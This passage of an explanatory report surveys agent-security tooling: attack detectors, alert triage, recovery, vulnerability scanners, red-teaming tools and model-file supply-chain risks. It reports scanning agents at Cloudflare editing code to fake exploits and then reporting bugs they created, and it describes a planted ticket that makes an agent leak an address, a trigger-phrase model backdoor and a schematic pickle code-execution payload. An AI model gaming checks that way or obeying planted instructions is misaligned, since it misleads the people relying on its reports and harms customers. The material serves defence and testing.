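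- False alarms: 199,980 × 0.001 ≈ 200 a day
- Attacks caught: 20 × 0.67 ≈ 13 a day
- Share of alerts that are genuine: 13 ÷ 213 ≈ 6%

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* that an analyst takes about an hour to review a security alert. At that pace, reviewing 213 alerts would take about 27 analysts one eight-hour day, and they would still miss seven attacks.

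Even if the benchmark's harmless tasks perfectly resembled real sessions, ADR's zero false alarms in 260 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.15%, or 2,300 false alarms a day. But about half of the alerts Uber's analysts reviewed were false, compared with 94% in this example. So either Uber's real false-alarm rate is probably lower than 0.1%, or genuine incidents are more common than 20 in 200,000, which is plausible given how often employees expose credentials.

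### What other companies can use

Uber has published the Sensor, the detector and the benchmark under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Uber's *ADR* page on GitHub, the release leaves out the prevention component and the Explorer, which generates new attacks to harden the detector before deployment.

The detector's setup instructions call for OpenAI and Anthropic API keys. A company that follows them sends records of its agents' sessions to two outside providers, whose guardrails might refuse to process attack material, as they did for Hugging Face. An open-weight model could avoid both problems, but someone would have to test how well it detects attacks, because the published detection rates are for the closed models.

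The retailer would probably also have to write its own code to convert NOOA's traces into ADR's format. Its purchasing agent is a NOOA program in Azure, while Uber's *ADR Sensor* page lists support for coding tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

### Numbat and Agent Watch

Open Source For You reported that Perplexity, the AI search company, released Numbat at the end of July, also under Apache 2.0. Numbat monitors agents on Mac, Linux and Windows machines. Like ADR, it can read saved sessions, but it also attaches to hooks, the points where an agent program calls outside software, so it can check an action when the agent takes it, without waiting for an hourly collection.

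In *numbat*, McRee (2026) tested Numbat for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats. When he had Claude Code scan a network with nmap, Numbat matched the scan to a built-in rule and recorded a finding in a local file. Numbat only monitors by default, but an operator can turn on blocking for chosen rules. It can also package the evidence for an investigation with a digital fingerprint of each file. Investigators can use the fingerprints to detect later changes to the package, but not changes an agent made to the session history before Numbat read it.

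Fixed rules are faster and more predictable than ADR's language models and don't need an outside provider, but they are narrower. The rule McRee triggered matches a named scanning program run with certain options, so an agent that wrote its own scanner in Python might well avoid it. A company could use Numbat to stop a short list of obviously bad actions and a tool like ADR to look for others.

A developer imports Palo Alto Networks' Agent Watch into a Python program, and it shows the agent's interactions in a local browser page, according to CyberArk's instructions. This helps the developer debug one agent, but a security team watching thousands of machines would need much more. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open source projects, dates the code to March 2025, well before the alliance existed, and lists it under Apache 2.0.

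### CrowdStrike's query model

CrowdStrike, which sells security monitoring, trains Nvidia's open Nemotron models to help analysts investigate. One model translates questions such as "which machines contacted this address last night?" into CrowdStrike's query language. In an August post, Nvidia reported 96% accuracy for this model in internal testing.

CrowdStrike reports that 96% of the queries the model generated after extra training were valid, meaning that they would run. To measure whether the queries would retrieve the right data, CrowdStrike compared them and their results with reference queries that people had checked. The model scored 2.50 out of 5 on this measure. Before the extra training, 58% of its queries were valid and it scored 1.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the trained model, with 94% of its queries valid and a score of 2.35.

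The training helped a lot, but an analyst still can't rely on the query. A query that runs but searches the wrong field may return nothing, which is easy to mistake for a sign that there is no threat.

It is also unclear which model produced the 96% score. NVIDIA and a CrowdStrike (2026) press release both attribute it to the small Nemotron Nano, but the test description names Llama Nemotron Super 49B. CrowdStrike may have run two tests with the same score, or somebody may have mixed up the names.

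### The alert-triage study

Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike trained a Nemotron Nano model to classify alerts as malicious or harmless, using real alerts from Windows machines that human analysts had already labelled. They trained the model on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, tuned it on 59,162 from the next two weeks, and ran the final test on 42,686 from the week after that. Splitting the data by time is a good choice because a deployed model also has to classify alerts that arrive after its training. However, CrowdStrike was evaluating its own system, and the data came from only one security centre.

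The baseline was the same model trained to give only a label. The new version reasons in writing before giving its verdict, which improved its verdicts but made its confidence scores unreliable. Once the model has written "this is malicious", it is almost certain to output the label "malicious", whether or not the reasoning was sound. Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a separate model, the calibrator, to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict and estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. CrowdStrike can then automatically close only those alerts where that probability is above a threshold.

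Analysts were comfortable with automatic closing at 98% precision, meaning that 98 of every 100 closed alerts really are harmless. Recall is the share of all harmless alerts that the system closes. The headline result is that recall at high confidence rose from 21.8% to 64.8%. The test-week figures make the gain look less impressive:

| System and confidence setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
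| Label only, high confidence | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Label only, medium confidence | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning with calibrator, high confidence | 90.8% | 64.8% |

The new system met the 98% precision target on the tuning data, but its precision fell to 90.8% in the test week. About 92 of every 1,000 alerts it closed were real threats, compared with 17 for the baseline at the same setting. The baseline's medium setting had nearly the same precision as the new system and closed more harmless alerts. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* nevertheless presents the gain as recall at 98% precision on the test set.

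The evidence is better for finding malicious alerts, where recall rose from 34.7% to 53.0% and precision stayed near 99%. A reasonable use for now would be to move likely threats to the front of the queue and delay automatic closing of alerts until CrowdStrike can keep its precision stable from week to week.

One attack can set off several alerts, so closing a genuine alert doesn't always hide the attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on simulated data. One version of a triage model closed 74 of 482 alerts, including 35 genuine ones, yet every attack the system had detected still had at least one alert open. Two other versions hid attacks, 15 in one case and four in the other. A company that wants to automate triage should therefore count hidden attacks as well as wrongly closed alerts.

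### Resuming an interrupted job

Agents can also fail without being attacked. If the purchasing agent's machine crashes after it has planned orders for 30 of 50 shops, starting again wastes that work. LangGraph, an open source framework from LangChain, saves the agent's state at each step so the job can continue from the last saved point, according to LangChain's *Durable execution*.

LangChain's tools handle errors according to their cause. Its *Fault tolerance* documentation recommends retrying after a network timeout, returning a badly formed result to the model so that it can try again, and pausing when only a person can fix the problem. If the model's provider is down, the agent can switch to another model. NVIDIA wrote in August that LangChain was adding these features, and LangChain's documentation now covers them.

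Switching to a backup model keeps the nightly job running, but the backup may make different mistakes. The retailer should test it on the same orders as the main model and keep the same external limits on both.

Resuming can also repeat an action. Suppose the agent sends an order for 400 crates, the logistics company accepts it, and the agent's machine crashes before saving the result. The saved state still shows the order as not yet placed. Vadim warns in *Durable Execution in LangGraph* that LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, including any requests to outside services. The logistics company would receive a second order, and store 12 would get 800 crates.

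The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent saves before it sends the order and includes with every attempt. The ordering service recognises the repeated number and returns the original result. The key should identify the job, such as "water for store 12, Tuesday night", rather than the order's contents, because the model might generate an order for 410 crates the second time. This works only if the logistics company's service checks the key.

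If it doesn't, the retailer can forbid automatic retries. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends running an action, such as charging a payment card, at most once when repeating it would do harm. The agent may then fail to order at all, so after a crash somebody has to ask the logistics company whether the order arrived.

### Restoring data, and what a backup can't reach

Teams can't rely on saved progress to recover data that an agent has damaged, because the saved state may include the damage. Veeam's Kanister is an open source framework for backing up and restoring data on Kubernetes. NVIDIA wrote that Kanister helps teams recover AI workloads and their databases to a "verified known-good state".

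The hard part of recovery is knowing which backup is safe to restore. If a planted sentence enters the agent's memory on Monday and the retailer notices on Thursday, Wednesday's backup also contains it. A causal record can help by showing when the agent first read the text. Restoring Sunday's backup removes the sentence, but also removes three days of legitimate changes that staff have to re-enter.

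A restore also changes only the retailer's own systems. If the retailer restores its order database to midnight, the 2:07 order disappears from its records but remains in the logistics company's. The agent may then find no order for water and place a second one. Before restarting the agent, the retailer has to compare its restored records with those of every outside service the agent used.

Some actions can't be undone. Once the lorry has left, the retailer can only arrange a return and pay for it. Replacing a leaked key stops further use of it but doesn't recover what a thief has already copied. The retailer also can't make a subcontractor forget customers' addresses.

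Pausing before such actions helps more than any recovery tool. LangChain lets a developer make the agent wait for a person's approval before it uses chosen tools, such as those that send email or delete records. The retailer could also ask the logistics company to hold overnight orders until 9:30, so that Ana can correct 4,000 to 400 before anyone loads a lorry.

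## Vulnerability scanning: finding flaws in code and in agents

Ana's 9:30 check catches a bad order only after the agent has placed it. Scanning tools look earlier, for the weakness that could lead to such an order. Alliance members use "scanning" to mean both finding flaws in code and finding flaws in agents.

Some tools look for bugs in code, such as an ordering service that never checks who is cancelling an order. Anyone who knows an order number can then cancel it, and an engineer can point to where the check should be. Other tools test how a model or agent behaves. The purchasing agent may obey a planted sentence on one night in fifty even though its code is correct. A code scanner would probably miss that, and a test of the agent wouldn't reveal the missing check in the ordering service.

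### How MDASH finds a bug

MDASH is Microsoft's codename for its multi-model agentic scanning harness, a system that directs more than 100 specialised AI agents to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes five stages:

1. Prepare: MDASH indexes the code, studies past changes and maps the places where an attacker's input could enter.
2. Scan: auditor agents follow paths through the code and write up suspected bugs with their evidence.
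3. Validate: other agents, called debaters, argue for and against each finding. They dispute whether an attacker could reach the bug and use it.
4. Dedupe: MDASH merges reports that describe the same bug.
5. Prove: where possible, MDASH builds an input that should trigger the bug and runs the program with it.

One flaw it found was in the Windows service that sets up encrypted VPN connections. The service copied a record containing the address of a small block of memory, but not the block itself, so two parts of the program each released the same block. Attackers can often use such a double release to take over a program, and here they needed only two network packets and no password.

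The mistake spanned six source files, so a scanner that read one file at a time would have missed it. The best clue was another place in the same code where a programmer had handled the copy correctly. Microsoft built its auditor agents to make such comparisons, and the debaters then challenge the results.

Microsoft uses several models because none is best at every stage. A strong model does the hardest reasoning, cheaper ones handle the many rounds of debate, and another strong model gives an independent view. If a debater can't refute an auditor's finding, MDASH treats the finding as more credible. This check is only useful if the models make different mistakes. In August, Microsoft's best configuration for customers used three OpenAI models, which probably make more of the same mistakes than models from different companies would.

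### What counts as proof

For memory errors in languages such as C and C++, MDASH can run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. The report and the input that triggered the error are good evidence because another engineer can use that input to reproduce the error.

Many bugs don't produce an error. The ordering service with the missing check, for example, would cancel the order and return a success message. To prove that flaw, a tester has to log in as one customer and cancel another's order, which requires knowing who should be allowed to do what. Microsoft says the prove stage applies where the type of bug permits it, so some findings may be supported only by the debate.

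Even memory errors can be hard to trigger. Windows has a logging component called CLFS that accepts only log files with a particular structure. Microsoft had to write a plugin that builds such files before MDASH could prove many of the suspected flaws in CLFS. A company with its own unusual file format would likely need to do similar work.

### MDASH's results

The strongest evidence is the list of bugs that Microsoft confirmed and patched. In May 2026 it credited MDASH with helping to find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) listed ten more in June, including two with severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. But the list doesn't show how many false reports engineers had to reject.

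Microsoft counted false reports in one internal test, in which it ran MDASH on StorageDrive, a practice driver with 21 planted bugs. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false ones. The driver's code has never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The test was a single run on one small target.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find bugs that people had since reported. It found 96% of 28 bugs in CLFS and all seven in the TCP/IP driver. Microsoft cautions that this doesn't predict the rate for future bugs.

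The most quoted scores come from CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open source projects. In the standard setting, a system receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the bug, and must produce an input that triggers it. MDASH scored 88.45% in May and 96.5% in June. Microsoft kept the same models for the June test and attributes the gain to better preparation and scanning. The May score may have used a stricter measure, in which case the real improvement was smaller.

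The measure matters a good deal. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, gave three scores for Microsoft's August version:

| Measure | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw, including one nobody asked about | 96% |
| Target | At least one of the submitted inputs triggers the intended flaw | 90.4% |
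| Final submission | The one input that the system chooses triggers the intended flaw | 86.3% |

Microsoft's chart compares MDASH's any-crash score with the scores of four rivals, which range from 83.2% to 85.6%. If the rivals' scores count only final submissions, they should be compared with MDASH's final-submission score of 86.3%, and its lead over the closest rival falls from more than ten points to less than one.

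MDASH missed 52 tasks in June. In eight it never identified the intended bug, in ten the validation stage dismissed a real bug as false, and in 34 it couldn't build a working proof. Requiring proof therefore reduces false alarms but also discards some real bugs. Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 failures, and the best combination solved 23. Some of that gain may have come from trying again, since results vary from run to run.

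Suleyman and Gallot reported that a small Microsoft security model can handle up to 90% of the work, with GPT-5.4 reserved for the hardest tasks, at half the cost of MDASH's previous best configuration. The retailer couldn't budget from that figure, because Suleyman and Gallot don't state what the previous configuration cost.

### A service in preview

NVIDIA named MDASH at the launch as part of an "open defense stack", but Microsoft offers it as a service, not as downloadable code. A small group of customers was testing it in May, and Microsoft (2026) expanded the preview to eligible organisations on 2 June. By September, MeriTalk was describing it as a code scanner within Microsoft Defender, the company's security product.

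The retailer already runs its agent in Azure, so it might accept this arrangement. The logistics company would have to give Microsoft access to its source code, even though it runs its services in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft promises to isolate customers from one another and to run code in sandboxes without internet access. Neither company could inspect the harness or run it entirely on its own machines, although the alliance's founders say defenders need to be able to do both.

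### Five other scanners

Other members have published more of their tools, but the tools differ in what they accept as confirmation.

Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* describes a workflow that starts where an attacker could, such as at a file upload, and reasons forward through the code. Many older scanners start with a dangerous operation and search backwards, which can produce warnings about code no attacker can reach. VulnHunter then tries to disprove each finding by looking for unsupported assumptions and gaps in the attack path. This is a sensible filter, but the model can still accept a persuasive argument that is wrong. The bank released VulnHunter on 16 July, according to Schmalbach's *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*.

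Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, discards any finding that lacks a working test. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains that agents would sometimes edit the source code to make their exploit work, then report the bug they had created. Cloudflare therefore runs each test against the original code. A separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, tries to refute each finding, and a different model later checks whether an attacker could reach the bug in production.

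Cloudflare's harness also follows connections between repositories, the stores that hold each project's code. A flaw in a shared library may be harmless until another program passes it outside input. Cloudflare can trace that connection because it can read the code of both the library and the program. The retailer and the logistics company each have only their own code, so neither could trace a path from the purchasing agent into the ordering service without the other's help.

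Atlas, from the cloud security company Wiz, resembles MDASH. Wiz says one agent argues that a bug is exploitable, another argues that it isn't, and a third decides. Atlas then installs the program and tries to trigger the bug. Wiz, now part of Google Cloud, reports that Atlas has found more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities in projects such as Kubernetes and the Linux kernel. As Wiz acknowledges, these findings are better evidence that Atlas can discover bugs than its CyberGym score, because CyberGym provides a description of each bug in advance.

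Visa built its harness while using Anthropic's Claude Mythos to examine its payment network. Visa found exploit chains in the network, in which an attacker combines several flaws, according to Open Source For You's *Visa Open Sources AI Security Harness After Mythos Test* (2026). *Visa Releases Its AI-Powered Cyber Defense System to Open Source* (Taneja and Kumaraswamy, 2026) describes the harness as a reference implementation that other security teams can adapt. Visa has since widened the choice of models and added a loop that returns a failed fix for another attempt.

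Cisco's Antares is a narrower tool. Given a repository and a type of weakness, such as command injection, it lists the files that may contain that weakness.

| Tool | Input | How it confirms a finding | Licence or availability | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnHunter | Source code, from the points an attacker can reach | A reasoning step tries to disprove it | Apache 2.0, but requires Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Code | Fixes across thousands of Capital One repositories, with no accuracy figures |
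| Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery Harness | Source code from connected repositories | A test triggers the bug in unmodified code | Open source starter skill. Cloudflare had not released the full harness in June | About 12,057 of 20,799 candidates survived validation |
| Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness | The systems behind Visa's payment network, in its own use | Assesses exploitability, and newer versions also validate fixes | Open source | Vulnerabilities and exploit chains in Visa's network |
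| Atlas | Source code | Agents debate it, then Atlas triggers the bug | Planned for Wiz Code, a commercial product | 90.9% on CyberGym and more than 200 new vulnerabilities |
| Antares | Source code and a type of weakness | None, so people check the listed files | Open weights for two models, after Cisco approves the user | File scores from 0.135 to 0.223 out of 1 |

"Open source" means different things for these tools. Anyone may change VulnHunter's instructions, but they still need a closed model to run it, although Capital One says other models could work. Cloudflare's starter skill is about 450 lines of instructions for a coding agent. It gives other companies a useful starting point, but it lacks the database, scheduling and second model that made Cloudflare's results possible.

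### What Antares can do cheaply

The Antares models have 350 million, one billion and three billion parameters. They are small enough to run on a laptop or a single graphics chip, so the retailer could scan its code without sending it to anyone. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) tested the models on 500 tasks drawn from 290 real repositories. Each model could run up to 15 read-only commands before flagging files as possibly vulnerable.

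The largest Antares model scored 0.223, almost the same as GPT-5.5, which scored 0.221 at its default setting and 0.229 with more reasoning. GLM-5.2, the far larger model that Hugging Face used in July, scored 0.186, and Semgrep, a widely used rule-based scanner, scored 0.086. The score combines the share of listed files that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable files that were found. For the largest Antares model, those shares were about 30% and 22%, so it missed most of the vulnerable files despite scoring well against the other tools.

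The same model scored 0.828 on repositories under 100 kilobytes, but scores fell sharply as the code grew, and GPT-5.5 outscored it on repositories above ten megabytes. Fifteen commands are enough to search a small project thoroughly but not a large one.

Each task cost less than $0.002. At about that rate, the retailer could check one repository for all 147 types of weakness in the benchmark for under 30 cents. But the one-billion-parameter model returns about three files per task, so the retailer would get more than 400 suggestions, many of them repeats and most of them probably wrong.

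False alarms on clean code may be the bigger problem. Every task in the test contained a known vulnerability, and Vijay and colleagues didn't run the part of the benchmark that uses patched code. The one-billion-parameter model named at least one file in all but 0.6% of tasks, so it might well name files in a project without vulnerabilities. It makes sense to use Antares to select files for a more expensive tool to check. Cisco likewise presents the list as a starting point for reviewers, not a replacement for other security checks.

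### CodeGuard: fewer bugs to find

Cisco's Project CodeGuard tries to prevent bugs while an AI agent is writing code. It supplies security rules, for example on passwords or database queries, that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor can consult. Cisco published it in October 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The standards body OASIS Open (2026) announced in February that Cisco had donated the project to the coalition.

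*Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, by a Cisco employee who posts as thbartle, describes a test with 2,717 coding requests. Two agents used the same model, GPT-5, but only one could consult the security rules. Scanners reported 415 problems in the code written without the rules and 264 with them, a drop of 36%. In one case, the agent without the rules loaded a user's data with Python's pickle format, which can run code hidden in the data. The agent with the rules avoided this risk by using JSON.

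The reduction seems real, since it appeared on all three sets of requests, two of which came from outside Cisco. But the largest set had few problems to begin with, and the share of samples with no reported problem rose only from 91.2% to 93.1%. The test also relied on automated scanners, which make mistakes, and used mostly short single-file samples. It doesn't show whether the safer code still did what the user wanted.

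### Testing the agent's behaviour

NVIDIA's Garak is an open source scanner for language models. It sends a model many test prompts, called probes, and uses detectors to check the replies for signs of failure. NVIDIA counted nearly 120 probes in 2024, covering problems such as planted instructions and leaked training data. Users can also write their own probes and detectors, according to PulseAugur's *NVIDIA tutorial details Garak for LLM red-teaming*.

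Garak is useful when the retailer is choosing a model, because the retailer can compare two candidates on a standard set of probes. Those probes don't cover crates or support tickets, so a model that reveals nothing in Garak's tests may still copy an address into an order once it has access to both.

Security testers use PyRIT, Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit, to automate and record attempted attacks on a particular system of their own, such as the purchasing agent. Microsoft says PyRIT is also the basis for a testing service in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents.

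RAMPART turns what the testers find into permanent tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced the tool's open source release on 20 May. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* explains that RAMPART builds on PyRIT and uses pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs, so the tests can run whenever a developer changes the code. RAMPART also tests harmless cases, because an agent that refuses every request would otherwise pass.

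NVIDIA describes Assert as Microsoft's open source tool for converting requirements written in ordinary language into tests that a computer can run. The retailer might write that customers' addresses must never appear in orders. Somebody would still have to check that the generated test covers the notes field as well as the delivery address.

### From a leaked address to a repeatable test

Suppose a clerk at the logistics company notices a stranger's home address in the notes of a water order. The retailer's trace shows that the purchasing agent had just read a support ticket containing a planted instruction.

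The engineers first build a safe copy of the situation. They invent a customer, give her an address that exists nowhere else, and put both in a fake ticket. They replace the logistics company's service with a stand-in that records orders but ships nothing. If the agent leaks the address again, they have reproduced the failure without exposing a real customer's address.

Next they use PyRIT to see how far the problem extends. They vary the wording of the planted instruction and its place in the ticket, and watch where the address turns up. Perhaps it appears only in the notes field, and only when the agent reads the whole ticket. They learn more from these variations than from repeating the original attack, which a developer could block by filtering out one phrase.

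Then they write the test. In plain pytest, leaving out RAMPART's own functions, it might look roughly like this:

```
def test_address_stays_out_of_orders(agent, fake_service):
    agent.run("Order water for store 12", ticket=PLANTED_TICKET)

    assert FAKE_ADDRESS not in fake_service.all_text()
    assert fake_service.crates("water") == 400
```

The first `assert` fails if the invented address appears anywhere in the order. The second fails if the agent doesn't order the right amount of water, which catches a "fix" that merely stops the agent from working.

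The engineers first run the test on the old agent to check that it fails. If it passes, either the test is broken or the failure is rarer than they thought. They then split the agent in two, so that the part that reads tickets can send only a number to the other part, and run the test again. Cloudflare likewise requires its automatic patches to turn a failing test into a passing one before a person reviews them.

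One passing run isn't enough, so RAMPART can repeat a test many times, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Open‑Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Embed AI Safety in Development*. If the agent leaks the address in 1% of runs, the chance that a series of runs shows no leak is:

- 10 runs: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- 100 runs: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- 300 runs: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Running the agent 300 times after every small change would be slow and expensive, so the retailer could run the test ten times for each change and 300 times overnight or before switching to a new model.

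The test checks only for the exact address, so it would miss "the house opposite the station". A stricter version could require the notes field to be empty or to contain one of a few approved phrases. The stand-in service may also differ from the real one. If the logistics company adds a "message to driver" field next month, the retailer's test will keep passing until somebody adds that field to the stand-in.

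### False reports and too many true ones

Cheap scanning can overwhelm software maintainers, many of them volunteers, with convincing but false reports. Cloudflare's figures suggest how large the problem could be. Its harness produced 20,799 candidates, of which only about 12,057 survived validation. Cloudflare combined these with results from another harness, for 13,841 findings in total, then removed 5,442 as duplicates and 1,154 as misdirected or low-risk, leaving 7,245 for its engineers.

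The best solution is to make the sender do this filtering. A maintainer who receives a test that triggers the bug can check the claim in minutes, whereas refuting a vague written argument might take an afternoon. Giving agents more information about each codebase also helps. When Cloudflare did this, the share of candidates that its validators rejected fell from 40% to 11%.

Proof doesn't reduce the number of real bugs, though, and 7,245 valid findings are still a lot of work. Cloudflare estimates that its system can find about 80 distinct bugs in a typical repository of 30,000 lines and draft fixes for them in around 14 hours. Putting those fixes safely into production then takes up to 20 days. Volunteers with day jobs can't assign staff to that work as a company can, so faster scanning may lengthen the backlog of unfixed flaws.

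A proven bug may also matter little if outsiders can't reach the faulty code, so Cloudflare's second model checks the company's own configuration to see whether they can. Someone scanning a public code library doesn't know how thousands of companies use it, and may call a bug critical when most users have the affected feature turned off.

### Attackers can scan too

The same tools could help an attacker find bugs. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, concludes that frontier AI is speeding up both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

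Cisco has tried to limit the risk by letting only users it verifies as defenders download the two smaller Antares models and by holding back the largest, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). The restriction looks fairly weak. Foundation AI's *antares-350m*, the model's information page, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which generally lets an approved user pass the model on to others. Cisco's Foundation AI group also gave the model no separate training to refuse harmful requests. However, Antares lists files and isn't meant to write exploits, so an attacker would still have to do most of the work.

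Capital One replies that attackers will soon have comparable tools anyway, so defenders need to search first. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the alliance's scanners, supports that premise. It also suggests that capable models are scarcer than harnesses, and that publishing a harness helps attackers less than access to a capable model would. But Microsoft, Wiz and Cloudflare all say that a good harness improves a model's results, so it must help attackers somewhat too.

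Whether open scanners help defenders or attackers more probably depends on the code. The retailer's ordering software is private, so open scanners clearly help the retailer, which can scan the code before an attacker sees it. Anyone can scan a public library, so the advantage there goes to whoever acts first. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while the maintainer has to write a fix and wait for users to install it.

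### What a clean result leaves open

No scanner can show that a program has no flaws. Cloudflare found that one run of its original skill caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together, and tended to catch the simpler ones. The company doesn't publish a miss rate because nobody knows how many bugs a real codebase contains.

Repeating the scan finds more bugs, up to a point. If each run had an independent 50% chance of finding each bug, two runs would find 75% of them and three would find 87.5%. Real runs do worse than this because they tend to find the same easy bugs and may all miss a subtle one. Changing the model between runs should help, since Cloudflare found that different models turned up different bugs in the same code.

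Scan results are more useful when they record what the scan covered. Cloudflare divides each repository into areas, pairs each area with types of attack, and keeps sending agents to the pairs that have had little attention. A result such as "three runs found no injection flaws in the order form" is better than "no vulnerabilities found", because the next engineer can see that nobody has checked the cancellation page.

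Scan results also go out of date. Wiz's *Rethinking Scanning for the AI Era* argues that a deep scan once a quarter can't protect code that changes every hour. Cloudflare's longest scan took just over 14 hours, so the company runs deep scans periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper tools for checking individual changes. The retailer could similarly run RAMPART tests on each change to the agent and a deep scan before a major release. Even if neither finds a problem, it should keep OpenShell's network limits and the logistics company's order checks in place.

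## Supply-chain security: model files, patches and agent skills

Much of what the retailer's purchasing agent runs comes from other people, so scanning the retailer's own ordering software doesn't cover it. An engineer downloads the model's weights, and the harness depends on open source libraries that need patches. The agent may also use skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular job. These make up the agent's software supply chain. An attacker who tampers with one of them doesn't have to break into the retailer's systems, because the retailer installs the harmful file itself.

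### Why loading a model can run code

PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, has long saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, which Python carries out in order. Most of them do something harmless, such as storing a piece of text. But Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a `GLOBAL` instruction fetches a Python function by name, and `REDUCE` calls that function with arguments from the file. Part of a file might look roughly like this:

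```
GLOBAL   builtins exec
TEXT     print("hello from the model file")
TUPLE
REDUCE
```

Python's `exec` function runs text as code, so this file prints a message as soon as someone loads it. An attacker would replace the code that prints the message with something harmful, such as a command that copies the machine's keys. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the file then returns the expected data, so the engineer would see nothing wrong with the model.

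If the purchasing agent loaded such a file, the hidden code would run inside the agent's process and could obtain its SPIFFE certificate and private key. OpenShell's network limits would still apply, which is a good reason to load an unfamiliar model inside a sandbox.

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files by reading their instructions without running them and listing the functions they import. It warns that the scan isn't foolproof. *SafePickle* (2026) reports that pickle scanners also often flag harmless models. PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts only weights, but the same paper reports that it refuses 15% of files on Hugging Face. Engineers may well turn this protection off when it stops their models from loading.

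### Safetensors, byte by byte

A Safetensors file contains only tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a description of them. Hugging Face designed the format this way so that it would hold no instructions.

Take a file with a single 2×2 tensor called `test`, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. Each number is a float32, which takes up four bytes. Following the specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* and the source code on Docs.rs, the file looks like this:

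| Bytes | Purpose | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Length of the header | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00`, which is 64 |
| 8–71 | Header, in JSON | `{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` and four spaces |
| 72–87 | The four numbers | `00 00 80 3F` `00 00 00 40` `00 00 40 40` `00 00 80 40` |

The JSON text is 60 characters long, and the software adds four spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The whole file is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes.

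Before using the numbers, the loader checks that the header is no longer than 100 million bytes and that the tensors follow one another without gaps or overlaps. Each tensor must take up exactly the space its shape requires, here 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, and the parts must add up to the size of the file. An attacker therefore can't append a program after the last tensor. If the attacker disguised a program as weights, the loader would read it as numbers and never run it.

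These checks don't verify that the numbers are correct. If someone changes the 4 to 400, the last four bytes become `00 00 C8 43`, but the file is still 88 bytes long and passes every check. Someone could also train a model to favour one supplier whenever a certain phrase appears in a stock record, then save it as a valid Safetensors file.

Safetensors can't store code, so a model with an unusual design may come with separate Python files. Running those is as risky as loading a pickle. NVIDIA credits Safetensors with "guarantees of no remote code execution", which is fair for the weights file but doesn't cover the other files in the download.

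Nvidia listed Safetensors among the alliance's launch contributions, but Hugging Face had contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that it had taken on the project on 8 April, more than three months before the alliance existed. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation, which is the PyTorch Foundation's parent, now holds the trademark and code repository, while two Hugging Face engineers still lead the daily work. Anyone can use Safetensors under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it is the default format on Hugging Face's platform.

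### Lightwell: patches for old versions

A safe file format doesn't help with bugs in the libraries around the model. Suppose the purchasing agent reads delivery sheets with version 2.3 of an open source library. A researcher finds a flaw, and the library's maintainers fix it in version 4.1. Upgrading would break other parts of the retailer's software, so the retailer puts it off and keeps running the flawed version.

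IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell is a service for this situation. Its engineers backport the fix, which means that they rewrite it to work in version 2.3. IBM (2026) and Red Hat's *Lightwell* describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A customer reports a flaw or asks for a fix to a particular version. An embargo can keep the details secret while the work goes on.
2. AI models and engineers confirm the flaw and write a fix for the version the customer runs.
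3. They test the fix. Techzine reported that AI helps with this step as well.
4. Red Hat signs the repaired package. It comes with the source code and a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside.
5. The customer connects its build system, which assembles its software, to Lightwell's repositories and downloads the package.
6. The build system can check the signature before it installs anything.

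Red Hat also submits the fix to the original project, whose maintainers can accept or refuse it.

Campus Technology described two repositories, one with rebuilt copies of current libraries and one with repaired older versions. Red Hat documents both as meeting Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for showing how software was built. At that level, the build service records which source code went into a package, in a form that a single developer can't easily forge. This makes it harder to tamper with the code between the source and the finished package, but it doesn't show that the fixes in it work.

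The repositories sit alongside the public ones, so if the retailer doesn't configure its build system to prefer Lightwell's copy, the system may keep fetching the flawed version 2.3 from the public repository.

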